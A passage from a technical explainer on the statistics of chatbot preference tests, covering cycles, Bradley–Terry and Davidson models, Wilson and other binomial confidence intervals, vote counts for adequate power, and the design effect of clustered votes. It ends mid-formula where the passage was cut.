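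Asking raters how strong their preference is would be more direct. Cohere's annotators can say that one reply is "much better" or "slightly better", but the company then merges the two. It found that using the full scale didn't change the ranking of its models. That is a reasonable basis for merging when systems make similar kinds of mistakes, but in the medicines example it would remove the only sign that something was wrong.

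Some researchers regard this insensitivity as a strength. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) reports that models with rare but significant errors received lower accuracy scores, while pairwise comparisons still identified them as strong. Pairwise comparison may be the better measure for a chatbot that suggests film titles, but the rare errors matter most for one that gives medication doses.

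### Opponents and cycles

A's 58% win rate is a result against B. Against a weaker opponent, A's win rate would go up without any improvement in A, so a win rate means little unless the report names the opponent. A win over B also doesn't imply a win over every model that B beats, because a group of raters can prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C.

| Rater | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
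|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose three raters rank chatbots A, B and C from best to worst. Rater 1 ranks them A, B, C, rater 2 ranks them B, C, A, and rater 3 ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three raters then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle and give no overall ranking, even though each rater is consistent. A's developer could truthfully report a 67% win rate by testing against B, and C's developer could do the same by testing against A.

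In the Condorcet paradox, majority preferences form a cycle in which most people prefer reply A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, estimate how often this happens with three replies. When they divided a population at random among the six possible rankings, about 6% of the divisions produced a cycle. They also prove that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of replies grows, if people's rankings come from particular random processes. Real raters agree about a great deal, such as preferring a program that runs to one that crashes, so the proof doesn't show how common cycles are among actual chatbots.

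*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) names three early models in an Arena dataset whose observed results form a cycle, so they can't be put in a consistent order: RWKV-4-Raven-14B, ChatGLM-6B and GPT4All-13B-snoozy. The cycle didn't affect the choice of a winner, because one model in the comparison beat all the others.

When win rates are close to 50%, chance can create an apparent cycle or hide a real one. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, notes that failing to find a cycle doesn't prove that there is none. Toyoda's test therefore assumes that the systems can't be ranked unless the votes provide strong enough evidence against this. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with 58% of 200 independent votes. The test statistic is about 5.1, above the 4.23 required at the 5% level, so the votes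 support a ranking. With 150 votes per pair and the same percentages, it would be about 3.9, which is too low.

### Bradley–Terry and Elo scores

The Bradley–Terry formula is easier to use with the logarithm of each system's strength, $s=\ln\pi$:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

Only the difference between the scores matters. Turning the formula round gives that difference as the log-odds of winning:

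$$s_A-s_B=\ln\frac{0.58}{0.42}\approx 0.32$$

Leaderboards often use the Elo scale from chess, which replaces the natural logarithm with 400 times the base-10 logarithm. On that scale, A leads B by about 56 points. Elo's original method moves points from the loser to the winner after every game, and moves more after an upset. Arena began with Elo scores, but Chiang and colleagues replaced them with Bradley–Terry scores, which they considered better for statistical estimation.

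The tie rule also affects Elo scores. In the example with 90 wins, 60 losses and 50 ties, A leads by 70 Elo points if the developer discards the ties and by 53 if the developer counts each tie as half a win.

The model's main assumption is that a single score describes each system against every opponent, so the odds of winning multiply along a chain of systems. In Zhang and Ranganath's example, A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. The odds are 1.5 and about 2.33, which multiply to 3.5, so under the model A must beat C about 78% of the time. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) points out that a plain win rate between two systems doesn't need this assumption.

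The assumption fails when the win rates form a cycle. Xing shows that Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce a set of win rates exactly only if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop of systems. In the three-rater example, each win has log-odds of $\ln 2\approx0.69$, so the total around the loop is 2.08. The best-fitting model gives all three systems the same score and predicts a 50% win rate for each pair, when the true figure is 67%.

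Bradley–Terry scores can mislead even when there is no cycle. Suppose A wins 55% of its votes against B and 55% against C, B wins 90% against C, and every pair receives the same number of votes. Bradley–Terry ranks the systems by their total wins. Per 100 votes on each pair, A has 110 wins and B has 135, so B ranks first even though A beats both other systems in direct comparisons.

Xing analysed 15,001 decisive Arena votes on 32 chatbots to see how far real votes depart from the score-based model. About 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds was cyclic, meaning that no set of scores could reproduce it. Chance alone would produce 2.5% on average and would exceed 3.5% only one time in twenty. The model is therefore not exactly right, but it lost very little accuracy in predicting votes, and no single cycle stood out. The evidence for cycles was also weaker when Xing counted ties as half wins.

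The gap between predicted and actual win rates is larger for related models. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 1.8 million Arena votes from 2023 and 2024. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against the same other models implied 60.3%. Across all pairs of versions of the same model, the log-odds of winning were about 1.37 times as large as the scores predicted, so a predicted win rate of 70% becomes 76%. Counting ties as half wins reduces the multiplier to 1.19.

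Bakshi and colleagues offer an explanation that drops Thurstone's simplifying assumption that a rater's impressions of the two replies are independent. Two versions of one model write similar replies, so a rater's like or dislike of their shared style applies to both and cancels out, and the few real differences decide the vote. This explanation fits the data, but they acknowledge that they haven't established the cause, and differences between voters could produce the same pattern.

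Correcting for the effect barely changes the leaderboard's order, because about 89% of votes are between unrelated models. The correction matters more to a company checking whether its new version beats the old one. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, win rates estimated from about 260 direct votes between two related models had a typical error of 3 points. Scores based on votes against other opponents remained 2.5 points off, however many votes were used. The two approaches are about equally accurate with a few hundred votes, and direct votes are more accurate with more.

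### When a system's opponents aren't chosen at random

A system's win rate across all its opponents depends on which opponents it met, and ranking sites have good reason not to choose them evenly. When one model nearly always beats another, one more vote on that pair adds little information, so Arena concentrated its votes on models of similar strength. HUMAINE uses the TrueSkill rating system to pick the pairs whose outcome is most uncertain.

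Strong models meet mostly strong opponents, which lowers their raw win rates. Suppose that system S beats strong rivals 60% of the time and weak rivals 90% of the time, while system M beats them 45% and 80% of the time. S does better against both groups. But if 80% of S's opponents are strong and 80% of M's are weak, their overall win rates are 66% for S and 73% for M. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) gives this as a reason not to rank models by average win rate, which counts every win equally, regardless of the opponent.

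Bradley–Terry scores largely correct for differences in opponents' strength, since a win over a strong opponent raises a system's score more than a win over a weak one. If the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, showing some pairs more often than others would affect only the precision of the scores. Because it isn't, the best-fitting scores also depend somewhat on which pairs received the most votes. Chiang and colleagues therefore divide each vote's weight by the probability of choosing that pair. This gives more weight to votes on rarely shown pairs, so that the scores estimate what the site would have found if all pairs had been equally likely.

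HUMAINE's published score similarly counts every opponent once, even those a system seldom met. To calculate it, Petrova and colleagues use their fitted model to predict how each of the 28 systems would do against each of the other 27, with half a point for a tie.

### Ties in the Davidson model

The basic Bradley–Terry model has no place for ties, so an analyst has to discard them or split them. The Davidson model of 1970 gives them a probability of their own. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, set it out as follows:

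$$P(A\text{ wins})=\frac{\pi_A}{D},\qquad P(\text{tie})=\frac{\nu\sqrt{\pi_A\pi_B}}{D},\qquad P(B\text{ wins})=\frac{\pi_B}{D}$$

where $D=\pi_A+\pi_B+\nu\sqrt{\pi_A\pi_B}$ makes the three probabilities add up to 1. The extra number $\nu$ describes how readily raters call ties. When it is zero, the Bradley–Terry model returns.

For 90 wins, 60 losses and 50 ties, the model gives a ratio of strengths of 90 to 60, determined by the decisive votes, and a $\nu$ of about 0.68, determined by the ties. With this $\nu$, the model predicts ties in 25% of votes between equally strong systems and in 17% where one system wins nine decisive votes out of ten.

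That prediction is the model's weak point, because Tang and colleagues found that closeness in rating hardly affected the number of ties. Ameli and colleagues also found that a single $\nu$ for all pairs fitted poorly. They used about 1.37 million Arena votes, 20.4% of them ties, and the standard models' errors on ties exceeded 10%. Giving each chatbot its own tendency to produce ties reduced the errors about a hundredfold. HUMAINE's model instead has a separate $\nu$ for each question, which allows for tie rates as different as 10% and 65%.

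## The Wilson confidence interval

A range of true win rates could have produced the developer's 116 wins in 200 votes. Wilson's method tests every possible true win rate against the votes, and the interval is the set of rates that are consistent with them. It excludes 50%, because a result as lopsided as 116 to 84 would be rare if A's true win rate were 50%, but includes 55%, because 116 wins would be unremarkable at that rate.

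Wilson (1927) set out the method in a four-page note, *Probable Inference, the Law of Succession, and Statistical Inference*. At the time, a researcher who reported an average with its standard error might add that the true average had a probability of about two-thirds of lying within one standard error of the reported one. According to the biographical page *Wilson Edwin*, Wilson objected that a true value can't have a probable location. He attached the probability to the interval instead, which is essentially the idea that Neyman later rediscovered and developed.

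### From the votes to the formula

The derivation starts from the binomial model, which treats $n$ votes like $n$ tosses of a biased coin. Each vote goes to A with the same probability $p$, and the votes are independent. The chance that A wins exactly $k$ of them is

$$P(X=k)=\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

Real votes would meet these conditions if the developer drew a new prompt, new replies and a new rater for every vote. The probability $p$ would then be A's true win rate. It wouldn't matter that some prompts suit A better than others, because every vote would be a new draw from the same mixture. The calculations below treat the developer's votes as independent, although they probably aren't.

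Under the binomial model, the observed share of wins, $\hat p=X/n$, varies around $p$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With a few hundred votes, the distribution of $\hat p$ is close to normal, so $\hat p$ lands within 1.96 standard deviations of $p$ about 95% of the time.

The score test uses this fact to check a hypothesised win rate $p_0$. It keeps $p_0$ if

$$\frac{|\hat p-p_0|}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}\le z$$

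where $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The standard error in the denominator depends on the hypothesised win rate, not the observed one. If the hypothesis were true, $p_0$ would be the real win rate and would determine how much the observed share varies.

For a hypothesised win rate of 50%, the standard error is 3.54 percentage points. The observed 58% is 2.26 standard errors away, so the test rejects 50%. It does not reject 52%, which is 1.70 standard errors from the observed rate. Above 58%, the test does not reject 64%, at 1.77 standard errors, but it does reject 65%, at 2.08. The lower limit of the interval is therefore between 50% and 52%, and the upper limit is between 64% and 65%.

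At the limits themselves, the distance is exactly $z$ standard errors. Squaring both sides gets rid of the square root:

$$n(\hat p-p_0)^2=z^2p_0(1-p_0)$$

Multiplying out and collecting the powers of $p_0$ gives a quadratic equation:

$$(n+z^2)\,p_0^2-(2n\hat p+z^2)\,p_0+n\hat p^2=0$$

For 116 wins in 200 votes, this is $203.84\,p_0^2-235.84\,p_0+67.28=0$, and its two solutions are 0.511 and 0.646. The general solution is the Wilson interval:

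$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The interval in most textbooks, the Wald interval, takes a shortcut. It estimates the standard error once, from the observed share, and uses that estimate for every hypothesised win rate. There is then no quadratic to solve, and the interval is simply

$$\hat p\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

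Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, trace this formula back to Laplace in 1812.

### The pull towards 50%

The Wald interval is centred on the observed win rate, but the Wilson interval isn't. Agresti and Coull write its midpoint as a weighted average of the observed share and one half:

$$\hat p\left(\frac{n}{n+z^2}\right)+\frac12\left(\frac{z^2}{n+z^2}\right)$$

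At the 95% level, $z^2$ is about 3.84, so the interval's midpoint is roughly the win rate A would have with two extra wins and two extra losses. If A wins 58% of 200 votes, the midpoint is only slightly lower, at 57.8%. If A wins 19 of 20 votes, or 95%, the midpoint is 87.7%.

The interval extends further toward 50% because the observed share varies most when the true win rate is near 50%. With 19 wins in 20, the observed share is 95%. A true win rate of 80% is 15 points lower, but the standard error at 80% is 8.9 points, so the distance is only 1.7 standard errors. A true win rate of 99% is just 4 points higher, but the standard error there is 2.2 points, so the distance is 1.8 standard errors. The votes are about equally compatible with both rates, so the interval has to extend much further below 95% than above it.

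The developer should still report a win rate of 58%. The pull toward 50% isn't based on an assumption that the two systems are equal.

Agresti and Coull turned the midpoint formula into a rule students can remember: add two wins and two losses, then use the Wald formula. With 118 wins in 204 votes, the rule gives 51.0% to 64.4%, the same as Wilson to one decimal place. They offered it for elementary courses, though, and in a comment on a later paper they wrote that they preferred the Wilson interval for statistical practice.

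### Three results and four intervals

The Clopper–Pearson interval, one of two other common intervals, also tests every possible win rate but uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal curve. Its lower limit is the true win rate that would give A a 2.5% chance of winning at least as many votes as it did. Its upper limit is the rate that would give A a 2.5% chance of winning no more votes than it did.

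The Bayesian beta interval starts from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each win rate was before the vote. A uniform prior treats every win rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. With this prior, the updated distribution after $X$ wins in $n$ votes is a beta distribution with parameters $X+1$ and $n-X+1$. The interval is the middle 95% of that distribution.

All four methods give these 95% intervals for a typical result and two extreme ones:

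| Method | 116 wins in 200 | 19 wins in 20 | 20 wins in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 51.2% to 64.8% | 85.4% to 104.6% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 51.1% to 64.6% | 76.4% to 99.1% | 83.9% to 100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 50.8% to 64.9% | 75.1% to 99.9% | 83.2% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 51.1% to 64.6% | 76.2% to 98.8% | 83.9% to 99.9% |

For 116 wins in 200, the choice of method hardly matters. The other methods' limits are all within about 0.3 percentage points of Wilson's, a small difference compared with the width of the interval.

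For 19 wins in 20, the Wald interval extends above 100%. A developer could cut it off at 100%, but that would not fix the more serious error at the lower end, where the Wald interval stops at 85% and the Wilson interval extends down to 76%.

For 20 wins in 20 votes, the Wald interval has zero width because the estimated standard error is $\sqrt{1\times0/20}=0$. This implies that the win rate is certain to be exactly 100%. When every vote is a win, Wilson's lower limit simplifies to $n/(n+z^2)$, which is 83.9% for 20 votes.

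*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports Wald intervals that ran past the possible range, and others with zero width, for language models' scores on a benchmark of 20 questions. The developer in the example could get the same problems if they broke the result down by prompt, because each prompt has only 20 votes.

The Bayesian interval is nearly the same as Wilson's in all three cases, but it means something different. Given the uniform prior, the developer can say that A's true win rate has a 95% probability of being between 51.1% and 64.6%, and about a 99% probability of being above 50%. The uniform prior is strange for two competing chatbots, since it makes a true win rate of 2% as plausible as one of 52%. This has almost no effect with 200 votes but matters more with 20. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives more weight to extreme win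 rates. For 19 wins in 20, it gives an interval of 78.9% to 99.5%, with a lower limit almost three points higher than under the uniform prior.

### How often each interval is right

Agresti and Coull calculated each interval's coverage directly. For a given number of votes and true win rate, they added up the probabilities of all the results whose interval would contain the true rate. They then averaged the coverage over true rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%, with the following results.

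| Votes | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64.1% | 95.5% | 99.0% |
| 15 | 81.9% | 95.3% | 98.0% |
| 30 | 87.5% | 95.2% | 97.3% |
| 50 | 90.1% | 95.2% | 96.9% |
| 100 | 92.2% | 95.1% | 96.5% |

Wald intervals miss the true share so often mostly because they stay centred on the observed share even when it is extreme, when they should be centred closer to 50%. Agresti and Coull show that the misses aren't explained by the intervals being too short. The Wilson interval is shorter than the Wald interval whenever the observed share is between 15% and 85%. For 116 wins in 200, it is 13.6 points wide, against 13.7 for Wald.

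Clopper–Pearson errs in the other direction. Its coverage never falls below 95%, whatever the true win rate, but that guarantee makes the interval wider. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, call it "wastefully conservative" and advise against it unless someone strictly requires the guarantee. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) notes that practitioners have kept using it and gives several examples from that year.

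The Wald interval's coverage also varies erratically with the number of votes, which an average doesn't show. Brown and colleagues calculated its coverage for a true proportion of 50%, which in a preference test means the two systems are equally good. Coverage was 95.1% with 17 votes, 90.4% with 18 and 91.9% with 40, so collecting more votes can make the interval less reliable. Coverage jumps because A can only win a whole number of votes, and a slight change in the total can change which results give an interval that misses 50%.

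Suppose A wins 26 of 40 votes. The Wald interval is 50.2% to 79.8%, which suggests that A is better. The Wilson interval is 49.5% to 77.9%, which includes 50%, so the systems may be equal. If they are in fact equal, the Wald interval wrongly indicates a winner in about 8% of 40-vote studies, and the Wilson interval in about 4%.

Textbooks try to prevent such errors with rules of thumb, such as requiring at least five or ten expected wins and as many expected losses. Brown and colleagues point out that a test with 40 votes and a true proportion of 50% passes easily, with 20 of each, but coverage is still only 91.9%.

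The Wilson interval's coverage fluctuates too, but less. It can be low when the true win rate is extremely close to 0% or 100%. With 100 votes and a true rate of 99.8%, for example, coverage drops to 83.8%. Agresti and Coull found that the ranges of true rates where this happens are very small, and that with 20 or more votes, no more than 1% of possible true rates had coverage below 90%. A developer whose system wins 998 votes in 1,000 is also unlikely to need a precise interval.

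Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for up to 40 observations. Above 40, they consider these two and the Agresti–Coull interval comparable, and recommend Agresti–Coull because it is the easiest to present. Agresti–Coull generalizes the rule of adding two wins and two losses. However, a follow-up paper, *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2002), found that it was always the longest of the alternatives to the Wald interval that were compared. Its simplicity also matters much less now that standard software calculates the Wilson interval in a single line.

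### A simulation for language models

Bowyer and colleagues repeated this comparison for language-model evaluations. The "CLT" in their title is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation. For right-or-wrong answers, their CLT interval is the Wald interval. They simulated models answering benchmark questions, but the same arithmetic applies to preference tests if we treat a correct answer as a win and a wrong answer as a loss.

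They drew 100 true success rates at random, with every value from 0% to 100% equally likely. For each rate they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 independent answers), which made 80,000 datasets, and they ran the procedure five times. They then calculated several kinds of interval for every dataset and counted how often each kind contained the true rate.

With 100 answers, the 95% Wald intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, close to the 92.2% that Agresti and Coull had calculated 27 years earlier. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the observed data many times, also contained the true rate less often than stated. The Wilson interval and the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior contained it about as often as stated, even in small samples, while the Clopper–Pearson interval was too wide. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson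 or the Bayesian interval.

That is good advice, but the 92.5% figure exaggerates the danger for most preference tests. It is an average over all success rates, including those near 0% and 100%, where the Wald interval does worst. Win rates between rival chatbots are usually nearer the middle. With two equal systems and 100 votes, the Wald and Wilson intervals both contain 50% exactly when A wins 41 to 59 votes, so both have 94.3% coverage. The Wilson interval is still worth using because it takes no extra effort and is more reliable if the sample turns out to be unexpectedly lopsided or very small. It doesn't correct for votes that aren't independent, which is a much larger problem for most studies.

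### Ties that count as half a win

The binomial model allows only two outcomes per vote. Under the half-credit rule a vote is worth 1, ½ or 0, so A's total is not a count of wins and the Wilson formula doesn't apply. The formula is easy to misuse here because software will still compute an interval from the total. In the earlier example with 90 wins, 60 losses and 50 ties, half credit gives A 115 points out of 200. Entering those numbers gives an interval of 50.6% to 64.1%, which is too wide.

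Ties make the win rate less variable. A tied vote scores ½, which is close to the average score, while a win or a loss is roughly half a point away from it. If $h$ is the half-credit win rate and $t$ the share of ties, the variance of a single vote is

$$h(1-h)-\frac{t}{4}$$

The binomial formula leaves out the second term, so here it gives a variance of 0.244 instead of 0.182, and a standard error of 3.5 points instead of 3.0. Adding and subtracting 1.96 times the 3.0-point standard error gives an interval of 51.6% to 63.4%.

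The error grows with the number of ties. In the earlier example with 21 wins, 14 losses and 65 ties, the binomial standard error would be 1.7 times the correct value, and a developer who used it could easily overlook a real difference.

The corrected interval relies on the same normal approximation as Wald's and is similarly unreliable with few votes. For a small sample, the developer can exclude ties and calculate a Wilson interval from the decisive votes, since these have only two outcomes. For 90 wins in 150 decisive votes, the interval is 52.0% to 67.5%. It applies to the decisive win rate, not the half-credit rate, but the two rates are always on the same side of 50%, so the developer can still use it to judge whether A is ahead. Alternatively, a Bayesian model with three outcomes can give an interval for the half-credit rate directly.

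### When the interval contains 50%

The Wilson interval contains 50% exactly when the score test doesn't reject 50%. Such a result doesn't show that the two systems are equally good, though many people read it that way. If systems A and B get 10 votes each, the Wilson interval runs from 29.9% to 70.1%, so the votes are compatible with equality, but also with A winning or losing two-thirds of the time.

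A developer who wants to show that two systems are equal must first decide what size of difference is too small to matter. They might count any true win rate between 45% and 55% as close enough to equal. The votes then support the claim only if the whole confidence interval lies within that range.

That takes far more than 20 votes. Even if the votes split exactly evenly, the 95% Wilson interval fits inside this margin only with about 380 votes or more. Equal systems rarely produce an exactly even split, so the developer needs about 1,050 votes for an 80% chance that the interval fits. The usual equivalence test uses a 90% interval, which is narrower, so it needs about 860 votes for the same chance.

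The developer has to choose the margin before seeing the votes. Otherwise, they could look at the interval of 29.9% to 70.1% and decide that anything between 29% and 71% counts as equal. No formula gives the right margin. For a chatbot that suggests recipes, a 55% win rate may not justify switching models, while a company with millions of users may care about 52%.

An interval can exclude 50% even when the difference is too small to matter. With 5,150 wins in 10,000 votes, the interval is 50.5% to 52.5%. If the votes are independent, A is almost certainly ahead, but the whole interval lies between 45% and 55%, so the systems are equal for practical purposes by the margin above. A developer who reports only that the difference is "significant" leaves out the second finding, which is more useful.

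### Comparing two systems' intervals

Developers often test several systems against the same opponent and plot an interval for each. Two intervals can overlap even when there is a clear difference between the systems, so readers are being too strict when they treat any overlap as a sign of no clear difference, as they tend to do.

Suppose A wins 120 of 200 votes against a baseline system, and B wins 100 of another 200 votes against the same baseline. The Wilson intervals are 53.1% to 66.5% for A and 43.1% to 56.9% for B, so they overlap by almost four points. The difference between the win rates is 10 points. For two independent samples, its standard error is

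$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_A(1-\hat p_A)}{n_A}+\frac{\hat p_B(1-\hat p_B)}{n_B}}$$

or 4.9 points, which gives a 95% interval for the difference of 0.3 to 19.7 points. That interval excludes zero, so A did better than B at the 5% level despite the overlap.

The two methods disagree because the chance errors in A's and B's win rates partly cancel out. The intervals are separate only if the gap between the win rates exceeds the sum of the two margins of error. The test of the difference uses the square root of the sum of the squared margins, which is smaller. Separate intervals therefore indicate a difference, but if the intervals overlap, the developer has to calculate the interval for the difference.

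This formula is also wrong if the same raters judged both systems on the same prompts. For such paired data, Bowyer and colleagues instead describe taking the difference between the two scores in each pair and calculating an interval for the average difference.

In a direct test of A against B without ties, a separate interval for B adds no information. If A's interval is 51.1% to 64.6%, B's must be 35.4% to 48.9%, because B's win rate is 100% minus A's.

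### A test with four options

Feng and Pilanci (2026), in *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, relied on interval overlap in a study of COALA, their method for training language models on people's preferences with modest computing power. The 107 volunteers saw four answers to each prompt, all from versions of the same Llama model. Three versions had received preference training, with COALA or the established methods DPO and ORPO, and the fourth had received only ordinary fine-tuning. The volunteers picked the most helpful answer to educational questions and the most positive film review.

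On the educational questions, COALA's answers received 39.1% of the choices. This is well above chance, since picking at random among the four options would select COALA 25% of the time. In a pairwise test, the same share would be a clear defeat. Feng and Pilanci's Wald interval of 29.9% to 48.3% excludes 25%. The Wilson interval with the same inputs is 30.4% to 48.6%. Its centre is still shifted towards 50%, even though 50% has no special meaning in this test.

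The chance level can also differ from 50% in an ordinary pairwise test. If a quarter of all votes are ties and the two systems are equally good, each should win 37.5% of all votes. A's 45% in the example with 50 ties should therefore be compared with 37.5%, not 50%.

Feng and Pilanci argue that COALA's advantage is statistically significant because the lower end of its interval, 29.9%, is above the upper ends for ORPO and ordinary fine-tuning, at 22.3% and 23.7%. That reasoning is sound for those two methods if the intervals are right. It doesn't cover the strongest competitor, DPO, which received 28.8%, with an interval of 20.2% to 37.4%. This interval overlaps COALA's, so only a test of the difference can show whether COALA's advantage over DPO is significant.

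The formula for independent samples doesn't work here, because a participant who chooses COALA's answer can't also choose DPO's. For two options in the same set of $n$ choices, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_A+\hat p_B-(\hat p_A-\hat p_B)^2}{n}}$$

With Feng and Pilanci's $n$ of 107, the standard error is 7.9 points. COALA's lead of 10.3 points on the educational questions then has a 95% interval from about −5 to 26 points, so these figures don't show that people preferred COALA to DPO. On the film reviews, COALA received 42.7% and DPO 24.8%. The interval for that difference is about 3 to 33 points, which does show a preference for COALA.

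However, each of the 107 people could answer 25 questions per category, so each percentage is based on up to 2,675 choices. No whole number of votes out of 107 gives 39.1%. Counting each person as one vote therefore understates the amount of data, although treating every choice as independent would overstate it. COALA's share ranged from 31% to 65% on the seven educational questions that Feng and Pilanci published as examples, so a different set of questions might have produced a noticeably different total.

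### How many votes a test needs

A developer can estimate the necessary number of votes before the test begins. The usual aim is 80% power at the 5% level, which means that if A really is better by a stated amount, the test has an 80% chance of producing a 95% interval that excludes 50%. For a true win rate $p$, the number of decisive votes is approximately

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.25}+0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

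The term with 1.96 is how far the observed win rate must be from 50% for the test to reject equality. The term with 0.84 is how much further the true win rate must be from 50% for the observed rate to pass that threshold in 80% of studies instead of half.

| True win rate | Votes for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 60% | about 194 |
| 58% | about 305 |
| 55% | about 783 |
| 52% | about 4,900 |

Confirming a lead half as large takes roughly four times as many votes. A test with a few hundred votes can detect a clear preference for one system, but it has little chance of detecting the small gains that separate one version of a good chatbot from the next.

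The developer's 200 votes were enough to detect a true win rate of 60%. If the true rate was 58%, the test had slightly more than a 60% chance of excluding 50%, so the developer was a little lucky that it did. Failing to exclude 50% would have been weak evidence against A.

Ties increase the total number of votes needed. To obtain 194 decisive votes, a developer needs about 260 votes if a quarter are ties and about 550 if 65% are. It makes sense to estimate the tie rate from a small pilot before paying for the full study.

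Some developers may care more about knowing A's win rate precisely than about proving that A is ahead. They need about 1,060 votes for an interval of 3 points either side of a win rate near 50%, and about four times as many for 1.5 points.

These numbers assume that the developer fixes the number of votes in advance. Checking the interval after every batch and stopping once it excludes 50% produces false winners far more than 5% of the time. The numbers also assume that votes are independent, and 200 votes from 20 people who each judge the same 10 prompts are usually equivalent to fewer than 200 independent votes.

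## When votes are not independent

The developer's 200 votes came from 20 people, each judging responses to the same ten prompts. If votes by the same person or on the same prompt tend to agree, the Wilson interval of 51% to 65% is too narrow.

### Unequal probabilities and dependent votes

The binomial model assumes that votes have equal probabilities and are independent, and independence is the assumption that usually fails. If every vote has a new prompt and a new rater, the binomial standard error still holds even when prompts differ. In the earlier example, A wins 90% of the votes on programming prompts, which are half of the total, and 26% on the rest. With 200 votes collected this way, the standard error would still be the binomial value of 3.5 points.

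Now suppose the developer draws only ten prompts and collects 20 votes on each. Before the draw, each vote still has a 58% chance of going to A, but the 20 votes on a prompt are correlated because they share that prompt. Ten random prompts might include seven about programming, for an expected win rate of 71%, or only three, for 45%. The standard error is 10.5 points, three times what the binomial formula gives.

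In most preference tests, votes are not independent for several reasons. Raters vote repeatedly, with the same tastes each time. Developers reuse prompts, often with a single reply from each system. In per-turn tests like those of Smith and colleagues, about six votes come from each conversation and share its topic, rater and earlier replies.

How much this matters depends on what the test is meant to estimate. If a bank cares only about the ten questions its customers ask most, and tests all ten, the choice of prompts adds no uncertainty. If five of them behave like the programming prompts above and five like the others, the standard error is 2.7 points, so the binomial interval is too wide. Most developers, however, want to know about prompts they haven't tested.

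### The design effect

A cluster is a group of votes that tend to agree because they share a rater, a prompt or a conversation. The loss of precision from clustering is easy to derive when all clusters are the same size. Let each cluster contain $m$ votes, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between two votes in the same cluster. A vote counts as 1 if A wins and 0 if A loses, so its variance is $\sigma^2=p(1-p)$.

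The variance of a cluster's total is the sum of the votes' variances plus the covariances between them. There are $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs of different votes, and each pair has covariance $\rho\sigma^2$:

$$m\sigma^2+m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2=m\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho]$$

With $n$ votes in all, there are $n/m$ clusters. If the clusters are independent of each other, their variances add up. Dividing by $n^2$ turns the variance of the total into the variance of the win rate:

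$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1+(m-1)\rho]$$

The fraction is the ordinary binomial variance, and the bracket is the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies that variance. Dividing the number of votes by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent votes that would give the same precision.

The developer's raters each cast ten votes. If we assume a correlation of 0.1 between two votes by the same rater, the design effect is $1+9\times0.1=1.9$ and the effective sample size is about 105. Using 105 votes instead of 200 in the Wilson formula gives an approximate interval of 48.5% to 67.0%, which includes 50%, so the test no longer shows that A is ahead.

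With a correlation of 0.1, a rater who has just voted for A has a 62% chance of doing so again, instead of 58%. The effect is small for two votes, but it adds up over a rater's ten votes because each is correlated with the other nine. The same correlation means that raters' personal win rates for A have a standard deviation of about 16 points, so their tastes vary considerably. A correlation of 0.04 would be enough to bring 50% into the developer's interval.

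Extra votes from the same people soon add little precision. With 20 raters and a correlation of 0.1 between votes by the same rater, 1,000 votes give about as much precision as 169 independent ones. However many votes those 20 raters cast, they can't give more precision than 200 people voting once each.

The design effect also raises the number of votes needed. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a rule of about $2.63/\delta^2$ decisive votes for a 90% chance of detecting a win rate $\delta$ away from 50%. For a true win rate of 56%, that is 731 votes. If each rater casts ten votes and the correlation between votes from the same rater is 0.1, the number rises to about 1,390.

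Dependence between votes usually reduces the effective sample size, but it can also increase it. Lee rules out an increase and so describes these totals as best cases, which is slightly too strong. If votes in a cluster tend to disagree, $\rho$ is negative and the design effect falls below 1. This could happen if every rater judged one prompt that favoured A and one that favoured B. Votes that share a rater's taste or a single pair of replies will normally agree, though.

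### Clustered standard errors

The developer doesn't have to guess $\rho$, because the votes contain evidence about it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences, for tests in which language models answer related groups of questions. In a preference test, with $s_{i,c}$ as vote $i$ in cluster $c$ and $\bar s$ as the win rate, the formula is

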